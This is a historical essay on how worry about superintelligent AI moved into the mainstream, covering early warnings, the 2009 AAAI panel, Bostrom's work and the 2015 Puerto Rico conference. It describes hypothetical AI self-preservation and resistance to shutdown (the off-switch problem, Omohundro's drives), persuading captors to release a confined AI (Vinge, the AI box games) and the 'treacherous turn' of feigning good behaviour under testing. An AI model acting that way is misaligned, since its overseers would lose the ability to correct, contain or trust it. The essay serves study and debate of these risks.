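# How concern about superintelligent AI moved from the fringe to the mainstream, and what the Asilomar AI Principles and later statements contributed

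## What is the worry, and what would make it mainstream?

Concern about superintelligent AI is the worry that people will build machines far more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Stories about creations that turn on their makers are older than computers. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) counts Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* among the forerunners of this concern. For most of the twentieth century, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and writers applied the worry to real machines. By late 2026, heads of AI companies, Nobel laureates and senators were voicing it, though prominent researchers and scholars still rejected it. Much of the change centered on a panel report, a list of principles, open letters and declarations by governments.

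### The argument and its terms

The simplest form of the worry is that nobody could correct an AI system that was more capable than people and pursued goals different from theirs. Even without malice, such a system could do harm because of a mistake in its instructions, if it could out-plan everyone who tried to fix the mistake.

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A program that can only beat the world champion at Go does not qualify, because it would also have to outdo the best chemists, generals and negotiators. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend or value. In Burden's example, a system told to find a cure for cancer would be badly misaligned if it began to experiment on people by force. An existential risk is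 a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested that superintelligence might arrive through an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than they do. It might take a year to produce a slightly better successor, which would then do the same job faster and better, and the improvements would compound. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The worry does not depend on an explosion, but an explosion would leave the makers less time to notice a fault.

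Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and by stopping anyone who tried to interfere, because it would make no paperclips if people switched it off. A more modest goal, such as making one million paperclips and then shutting down, does not obviously help. The system can never be quite certain of its count, so it could keep making success slightly more probable by recounting, and more probable still by filling the planet with counting machines. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued more generally that, whatever its goal, a system will achieve more of it by continuing to exist, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

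Burden summarises work by Soares and colleagues on why an off switch may not solve the problem. Designers have to give shut-down a value on the same scale as finishing the task. If they set it too low, the system does better by preventing anyone from pressing the switch. If they set it too high, the system does better by getting people to press it. If they balance the two so that the system is indifferent, it can take a large risk, keep the result if the risk succeeds, and force a shut-down if it fails. None of these settings produces what researchers call a corrigible system, meaning one that its overseers can easily correct.

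These arguments assume Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the conjecture that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. The paperclip and off-switch arguments also assume that the system is an expected-utility maximiser, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose that way. The off-switch result is therefore a reason for concern about one kind of design, and how far it applies to others is an open question.

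### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities both study the harms of AI, but only AI safety grew up around this worry. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In debates about superintelligence, the term refers mainly to work on systems that escape human control, including whether a future system would let its operators switch it off. AI ethics is research and policy on harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. An ethics researcher might study whether a bank's lending software turns down applicants because of their race. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety to early work on alignment and to the writings of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk. According to the paper, AI ethics came out of a longer tradition of studying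 how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible, documented harm.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,555 papers. They found that ethics researchers had long studied injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. Both groups were concerned about transparency and weak governance. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as open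 confrontation. These classes were based on a language model's scores for how far each paper addressed the other field and combined the concerns of both, so "disengagement" doesn't imply a deliberate refusal to talk. A paper on a narrow technical problem would probably be classed the same way.

Anyone measuring how far the worry has spread has to separate it from concern about AI ethics. A legislature that outlaws biased hiring software has acted on AI ethics, but its members may never have thought about superintelligence.

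### Four senses of "mainstream"

A worry can be mainstream in at least four senses. *Salience* means that people have heard of it, and *belief* means that they find it plausible. Polls can measure both. *Endorsement* means that people publicly support a text about it, usually by signing. *Priority* means that people spend money or pass laws to address it, which shows up in budgets and statutes. The four don't always occur together, since a person may know the argument but think it silly, or think it sound but do nothing about it.

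A 2023 letter shows how much these can differ. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It was published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 by a group of entrepreneurs and academics. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures and set off a loud public argument, so salience and endorsement both rose. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) then emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in conversation. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned of, and almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".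 The signatories who contributed wanted to slow a race between companies, give developers a justification for caution, or make regulators and the public pay attention, and their fears included misinformation and lost jobs.

The paper was coursework without peer review, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it, so its proportions can't be generalized to all the signatories. But even a handful of cases shows that experts can endorse a text without believing its gravest claims. FLI opened its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) with a notice that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. As for priority, Struckman and Kupiec observed some weeks later that developers were still releasing new models rapidly.

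### Four kinds of text

How much a signature reveals depends on what the signatory agreed to. A set of principles lists norms and leaves their application open. The Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) range from personal privacy to superintelligence, and a signatory does not have to say which of them mattered. They also have no deadline, so there is never a date on which anyone can declare that they have failed.

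An open letter that makes a demand says who should do what, and often by when. FLI's pause letter did all three, and added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It quoted the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that nobody was doing such planning. If a demand like this is not met, the public can see that it failed. It also asks signatories to accept a proposed remedy as well as an account of the problem, although Vardi's case suggests that some will sign while accepting little of either.

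In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single-sentence, 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is short and proposes no remedy, which gives signatories little to object to. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that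 people can express publicly without seeming extreme. If the organisers were right, some experts had believed in the risk for some time before they found a statement they could endorse.

A declaration by states differs from a statement signed by individuals because governments negotiate its wording and each can refuse a phrase. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also named unintended "issues of control" as a source of risk. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The governments resolved to study the risks together, to build policies that might differ from country to country, and to meet again in 2024, but they did not commit to passing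 any law. A declaration still brings the worry closer to being a priority than a professor's signature does, because governments control budgets and can legislate.

### The 1975 conference and the AI meetings at Asilomar

Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, was famous among biologists before AI researchers met there. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria could make people ill, for instance by carrying genes from a tumour virus into the human gut. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a voluntary moratorium until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally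 observed it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists (the library counts 150), together with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to decide whether to lift the moratorium. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go on under strict guidelines. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* records the two basic principles they adopted: scientists should make containment part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these principles. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from standard laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers on exit, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on strains of bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws in those years but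 passed none. However, the NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, credited the success to scientists who had raised the alarm about their own work, and wrote that thirty years of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, is less admiring. He notes the criticism that participants kept to technical risk and shut out wider ethical and social questions. He also notes that Stanford University filed for a patent on the technique three months before the meeting, and that researchers in San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone insulin.

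In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, also met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI, and came away largely sceptical of the worry. In January 2017 FLI held its Beneficial AI conference there, and the participants agreed on the 23 principles. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the biologists stopped work first and then met to write rules, whereas FLI called for a pause only in 2023, six years after its principles. In 2004 Berg had doubted that the Asilomar model would succeed again in newer disputes over stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic self-interest and deep conflicts of values already divided the parties.

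## Why did most AI researchers dismiss the worry before 2012?

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel judged this unlikely and suggested telling the public so. The worry was by then almost sixty years old. Two of the most eminent mathematicians of the early computer age had raised it, and a few small organisations had begun to work on it. Researchers had several reasons for paying it little attention, some of them good.

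### Early statements, 1951 to 1993

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, gave one of the first warnings in a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told listeners that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he considered such machines a "remote" prospect but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if they came at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. This was more a prediction than an argument. A year earlier, in a passage that Burden quotes, Turing had admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views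 on machine intelligence, but he defended publishing them because conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. A simple checkers program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat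 the person who had written it.

Wiener's second point was that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so criticism may come too late to be of use. He imagined a bottle factory with a program to maximise production. The owner could switch it off, but he might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he could not sell, before learning that he should have done so six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to correct need to make certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

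Researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener's version does not require superintelligence. He expected the human brain to remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, but still thought a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose was dangerous.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he was mostly looking forward to it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. He acknowledged the danger in his proviso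 about docility but did not discuss it further.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, thought that Good had stopped too soon. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point. He wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was "one possibility" afterwards, but he was not sure it was the most frightening one, since survivors might end up in the position that animals now have among humans.

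Vinge also doubted that people could protect themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines, physically or by rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within several years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead the masters to open the door. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so he expected competitors to build the unrestricted kind. He expected laws to fail for the same reason, because any country or company that obeyed them would let someone else get there first. But he allowed that the Singularity might never come, because if single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, the computers of 1993 might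 fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

### The first organisations

Before 2000, people had written about the worry, but no institution was devoted to it. In July of that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the mission on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute therefore began by trying to build the kind of AI it later became known for warning about. Yudkowsky expected the first AI system able to rewrite itself to gain almost unlimited physical power over the world, whatever anyone did. He thought the outcome would then depend on whether its makers had made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people.

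This raised the question of whose values such a system should serve. Yudkowsky's answer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, was that the system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act only where those improved wishes agreed. Burden points out that Yudkowsky meant this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and that it left much unsettled, including how much agreement would be enough. In 2007 the institute changed its mission and moved away from trying to build advanced AI. By 2010 Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They said they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and did not see it as their job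 to predict whether it would go well or badly.

Yudkowsky also ran a rough test of Vinge's claim about confinement. In what he called the AI box experiment, he played a confined AI system and tried to persuade another person, by conversation alone, to let him out. The *Timeline* lists three such games between 2002 and 2005, and the other person gave in each time. Three games between volunteers can show that a determined person sometimes talks another into something unwise, but they are weak evidence about machines because no machine took part.

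Bostrom gave the worry a place in a university when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects, of which advanced AI was only one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had already compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

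*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system of any design, even one without a harmful goal, would tend to behave in certain ways unless its designers took steps to prevent it. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. The system would try to survive, acquire resources, and protect both its goal and whatever it used to measure success. A chess program, for example, would resist coming to value something else because it would then win fewer games, and winning games is what it currently values. The system would also study and improve its own workings, because a better system achieves more of its goal. Good had assumed that an intelligent machine would design better ones, and Omohundro gave a reason why it would do so without being told to.

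Even the few people who discussed the argument disagreed about it. Mark Waser replied in the same year that intelligent beings would tend to behave ethically, and that highly capable systems were therefore less of a threat than Omohundro claimed. Neither could point to a system that would settle the matter.

Very few people took part in this work. Bostrom (2009) counted "three serious books and one major paper" in recent years on existential risks of all kinds, from asteroids to engineered diseases. The 2010 paper on the Singularity Institute's aims had seven authors. Money was also scarce, and the *Timeline* identifies Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the key funders of the early organisations. A student could easily have finished a doctorate in AI in those years without meeting anyone who worked on the problem.

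### The 2009 panel

The first formal response from mainstream AI research came from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 he convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because technology enthusiasts and worried outsiders were increasingly vocal about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven.

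According to AAAI, the panel was to respond to concerns about humans losing control of computer-based intelligences, including concerns raised by Good and Vinge, and to report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. It was also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave.

The panel's 25 members, counting its two chairs, included Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Barbara Grosz, as well as Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later became well-known sceptics. Nineteen members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, after several months of discussion by email and telephone. The photograph of those attending shows Ng but not Etzioni.

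Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro and Vinge were all absent, and so were Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the best-known optimist and pessimist about superhuman machines. The chairs presumably wanted the judgement of people who built AI systems, and chose members accordingly. But this meant that the members read some of the arguments for the worry with nobody present to defend them, or likely to notice if the panel misunderstood one. The meeting was also private, whereas the biologists had invited journalists to theirs in 1975.

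The panel worked in three subgroups, the first of which dealt with the pace of progress and concerns about control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published that August, reported that this subgroup found the public, science-fiction writers and futurists too quick to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the practical problems of putting AI to use. Some people expected a utopia and others a catastrophe. The chairs grouped these expectations together because both involved drastic change and often a loss of control over machines.

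The second subgroup studied shorter-term challenges. Its members wanted more research on protecting privacy, on smooth transfers of control between machines and people, and on systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also feared that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malicious software, which might secretly learn about a person over a long period and then do costly damage. The chairs knew of no such attacks, but they recommended starting work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". AAAI's web page lists this subgroup as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The subgroup may simply have been renamed, but the published findings contain little about when disruptive advances might come and a good deal about privacy and security.

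The third subgroup took up ethical and legal questions. Its members discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious and unforeseen mistake, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. They also asked how people would respond to machines that appeared to have feelings. Horvitz had already built one, a system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that.

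The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The first subgroup therefore suggested explaining to people and organisations how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and sharing the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists". It also wanted to teach people outside the field about AI's promise and turn their attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on.

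The members nevertheless agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. This recommendation was consistent with Wiener's views. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and of the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely an explosion was and what risks it would bring.

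This second concession is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach, because researchers who still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood had little basis for assuring the public that the likelihood was low. The interim report also contains very little of the reasoning the subgroup wanted to share. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and did not say where they thought Good or Vinge had gone wrong. They recorded the opinion of a group of experts, which is worth something, but a reader can't check it.

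They came closest to giving a reason when they explained why the likeness to the 1975 conference was limited. They had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with scientists who took responsibility for their work, and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' had been. But "the symbolism stops there", they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium, under pressure from a sudden new ability to alter genes. AI had no moratorium and no comparable breakthrough. Its progress had been "relatively graceful", and researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some members thought the urgency came from non-experts, who were responding to things like Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film that was about to follow it.

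Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 conference, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public early. He said that once the sides were entrenched, as they had become over genetically modified food, people would only "talk right past each other".

The panel was not unanimous. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, reports a conversation with David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control. He would not commit himself to a date, but he thought that computers could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became truly helpful. He expected this to be followed by what he called the AI chain reaction, in which a computer makes a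 better version of itself, and that version does the same. This is Good's intelligence explosion, so the head of the subgroup that reported scepticism about it believed that it would happen. The post does not show whether he also thought it dangerous. It rejects his view altogether, on the ground that people think in ways that computers never can.

Another member, Mitchell, changed his mind in a different direction. He told The New York Times that he had gone to the meeting optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He came away wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting on people's personal lives. He had become more concerned about what is now called AI ethics, but he seems to have remained doubtful about superintelligence.

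The panel meant to calm the public, but the newspaper put the worry on its front page, and readers could easily have missed the panel's scepticism. The headline was that scientists worried that machines might outsmart people, and the article began with a debate about limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. It reported only further down that the researchers had generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. They were more concerned about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and criminals who might use a synthetic voice to pass as human.

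### How good were the reasons?

The panel is the best evidence of what established researchers thought in those years, although Horvitz and Selman did not survey a random sample of the field. McAllester's case also shows that there was some disagreement despite the "overall skepticism." Four reasons for dismissing the worry recur in the report and in other writing of the period.

Many scientists distrusted the worry because of the people and ideas associated with it. Kurzweil had predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress, and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. In the summer of 2009, a new organisation called Singularity University began offering courses to prepare people for it. The small groups that worried about AI were close to transhumanism, a movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind with technology. Even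 people who took other existential risks very seriously distanced themselves from these ideas. According to Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's odds of surviving the century at no better than even. But in *Our Final Century* Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and he too compared belief in the singularity to the Rapture.

Rees and Horvitz had some excuse, since researchers can't examine every alarming claim and it is sensible to be suspicious of one that comes with extravagant forecasts. But those forecasts gave little reason to dismiss the worry after examining it. Wiener's bottle factory example didn't depend on Kurzweil's dates or his utopia. By treating utopian and catastrophic predictions as two versions of one radical view, the panel made it harder to reject one and still consider the other. People at the Singularity Institute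 saw that the association was hurting them. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the institute, opened a chapter on the intelligence explosion by listing what he was not claiming, because the public connected the word "singularity" with ideas he didn't want to defend. The institute later gave up the word and sold the name to Singularity University.

Most of the arguments had also appeared outside the places where AI researchers published. Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium and the *Whole Earth Review*, and Bostrom for a journal of futures studies. Omohundro spoke at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small group of researchers' term for machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky wrote largely for his own institute and for blogs. The specialists best able to find mistakes in the arguments had therefore seldom refereed them. A busy researcher had a fair reason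 not to have read work published in these places, but the panel did not, because its task was to review the arguments. That reason also did not apply to Wiener's article, which had appeared in 1960 in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals.

Slow progress was a much better reason. Good had forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and nobody had built one. Vinge admitted in 1993 that, as the writer Charles Platt had noticed, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Researchers who had watched so many promises fail were right to distrust the next date. In 2009 they also had no sign that the pace was about to change, although the chairs observed that real-world applications were multiplying faster. However, slow progress is evidence about when superhuman machines might arrive and has almost no bearing on whether people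 could control them. McAllester could accept the field's record and still think that the chain reaction was certain to come. Researchers could reasonably leave the problem to later generations if they expected the chain reaction in a hundred years, but not if they expected it in twenty, and in 2009 they had no good way of ruling out the earlier date.

The strongest reason was that nobody had a system to experiment on. No AI system in 2009 could redesign itself, form a plan to avoid being switched off, or persuade its operators of anything. Omohundro's drives were deductions about machines that did not exist, and they assumed that such machines would pursue goals consistently, which few working systems did in any interesting sense. Burden, who takes the risk seriously, calls Rees's scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the early ideas had neither the formal framework nor the observations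 to support such grand claims. Even an engineer who fully agreed with Omohundro's paper would have struggled to say what to do about it. Malicious software already existed, and so did people who wanted to make it more harmful. That may be why the panel was willing to prepare for AI-assisted crime before there was any evidence of it, but not for loss of control.

Because there was nothing to test in 2009, it was reasonable to give the worry a low priority, and the panel's modest request for research on verification and definitions was reasonable too. But the sceptics also had no experiments showing that loss of control was unlikely, so there was no justification for telling the public that it was.

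## What changed between 2012 and 2016?

In January 2015 Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, told a conference in Puerto Rico that his colleagues were changing their minds. In his slides, titled *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no urgent need to act, and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By 2015 he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed to progress that seemed to be accelerating dramatically. This was an insider's impression, since he gave no figures and had helped to organise the conference, but he had also co-written the sceptical 2009 report.

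### Machines that began to see and hear

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work. For over fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search that assumed something else would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but in practice very little could. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once software could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect it to the older methods, which made them more useful.

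The advance came from deep learning, which uses large neural networks. These are programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples. Burden dates the breakthrough to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up networks invented decades earlier. Over the next few years, such networks became good at recognising images, matched human players at most Atari video games and beat a world champion at Go. A chart Burden reproduces shows the computing power behind leading systems doubling about every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015.

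AI researchers had not predicted this. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed only more data and several orders of magnitude more computing power, but many researchers had meanwhile moved away from neural networks. The surprise weakened one of the better reasons for setting the worry aside. In 2009 the panel's chairs could say that AI had progressed gradually, with nothing comparable to the sudden ability to alter genes. By 2015 AI had arguably made a comparably sudden advance.

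The pace of progress, whether slow or fast, did not show whether people would keep control of intelligent machines. Selman also thought important questions about the machines' abilities were still open. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but Selman did not know whether machines would soon have the common sense to work that out.

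### Bostrom's book and the famous worriers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought together arguments that had been scattered across conference papers and websites, including the orthogonality thesis and Omohundro's drives, which Bostrom developed under the name "instrumental convergence". He thought it would be very hard to specify a goal that remained safe when a superintelligent machine pursued it. He called it "perverse instantiation" when a system achieves its goal in an unexpected and harmful way. Burden gives the example of a system that solves world hunger by killing people when they become hungry.

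Bostrom argued that testing might not reveal such a fault. A system that was still weak, and could predict that its makers would correct any misbehaviour, would do best to behave well until they could no longer interfere. He called the moment when it stopped cooperating the "treacherous turn". This argument made the worry harder to dismiss but also harder to test, because good behaviour in the laboratory was little evidence either way.

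Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Many AI researchers disliked it, and some dismissed it as philosophy, which is not an objection to any step of its argument. But they had a fair complaint that the book contained little that someone training a neural network in 2014 could act on.

Most people heard about the concern from celebrities. In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depended on who controlled it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone could. That October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In March 2015 Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence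 Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted Musk calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and Hawking warning that it "could spell the end of the human race".

Musk, Hawking and Gates did not do AI research, and their critics said so. TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused them of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they did not truly understand. This criticism did not fit Russell, who had co-written the field's standard textbook and had begun to speak publicly about the problem in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared.

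### New institutes

Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Rees had once compared belief in the singularity to the Rapture, but he now helped create an institute where people would study superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Tallinn as one of the five founders of FLI, along with Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Tallinn had already been a key funder of the earlier organisations, so the two institutes are not quite independent signs of growing interest.

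A third project came from the mainstream of the field. In early 2014 Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, asked Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects on people and society, with a new report every five years. Stanford agreed that June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the idea to the panel and suggested eighteen topics, including privacy, law, warfare and delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals. Another topic was the loss of control of AI systems, and he asked whether this was possible, how it might happen and what research would help people understand it.

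Horvitz expected missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced, and he asked whether premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. But in 2009 his panel had suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In 2014 he treated their likelihood as an open question, writing that studies could reduce anxiety either by showing that the outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

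### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from CSER and funding from Tallinn. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covered the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to repeat anyone's remarks without permission. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), roughly 70 researchers attended.

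The 2009 panel had discussed the arguments for concern without any of their best-known proponents, but several attended this meeting. The organising committee included Selman, Horvitz, Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. In the session on the intelligence explosion, Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and the panellists included Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Proponents could now answer objections from people who built AI systems.

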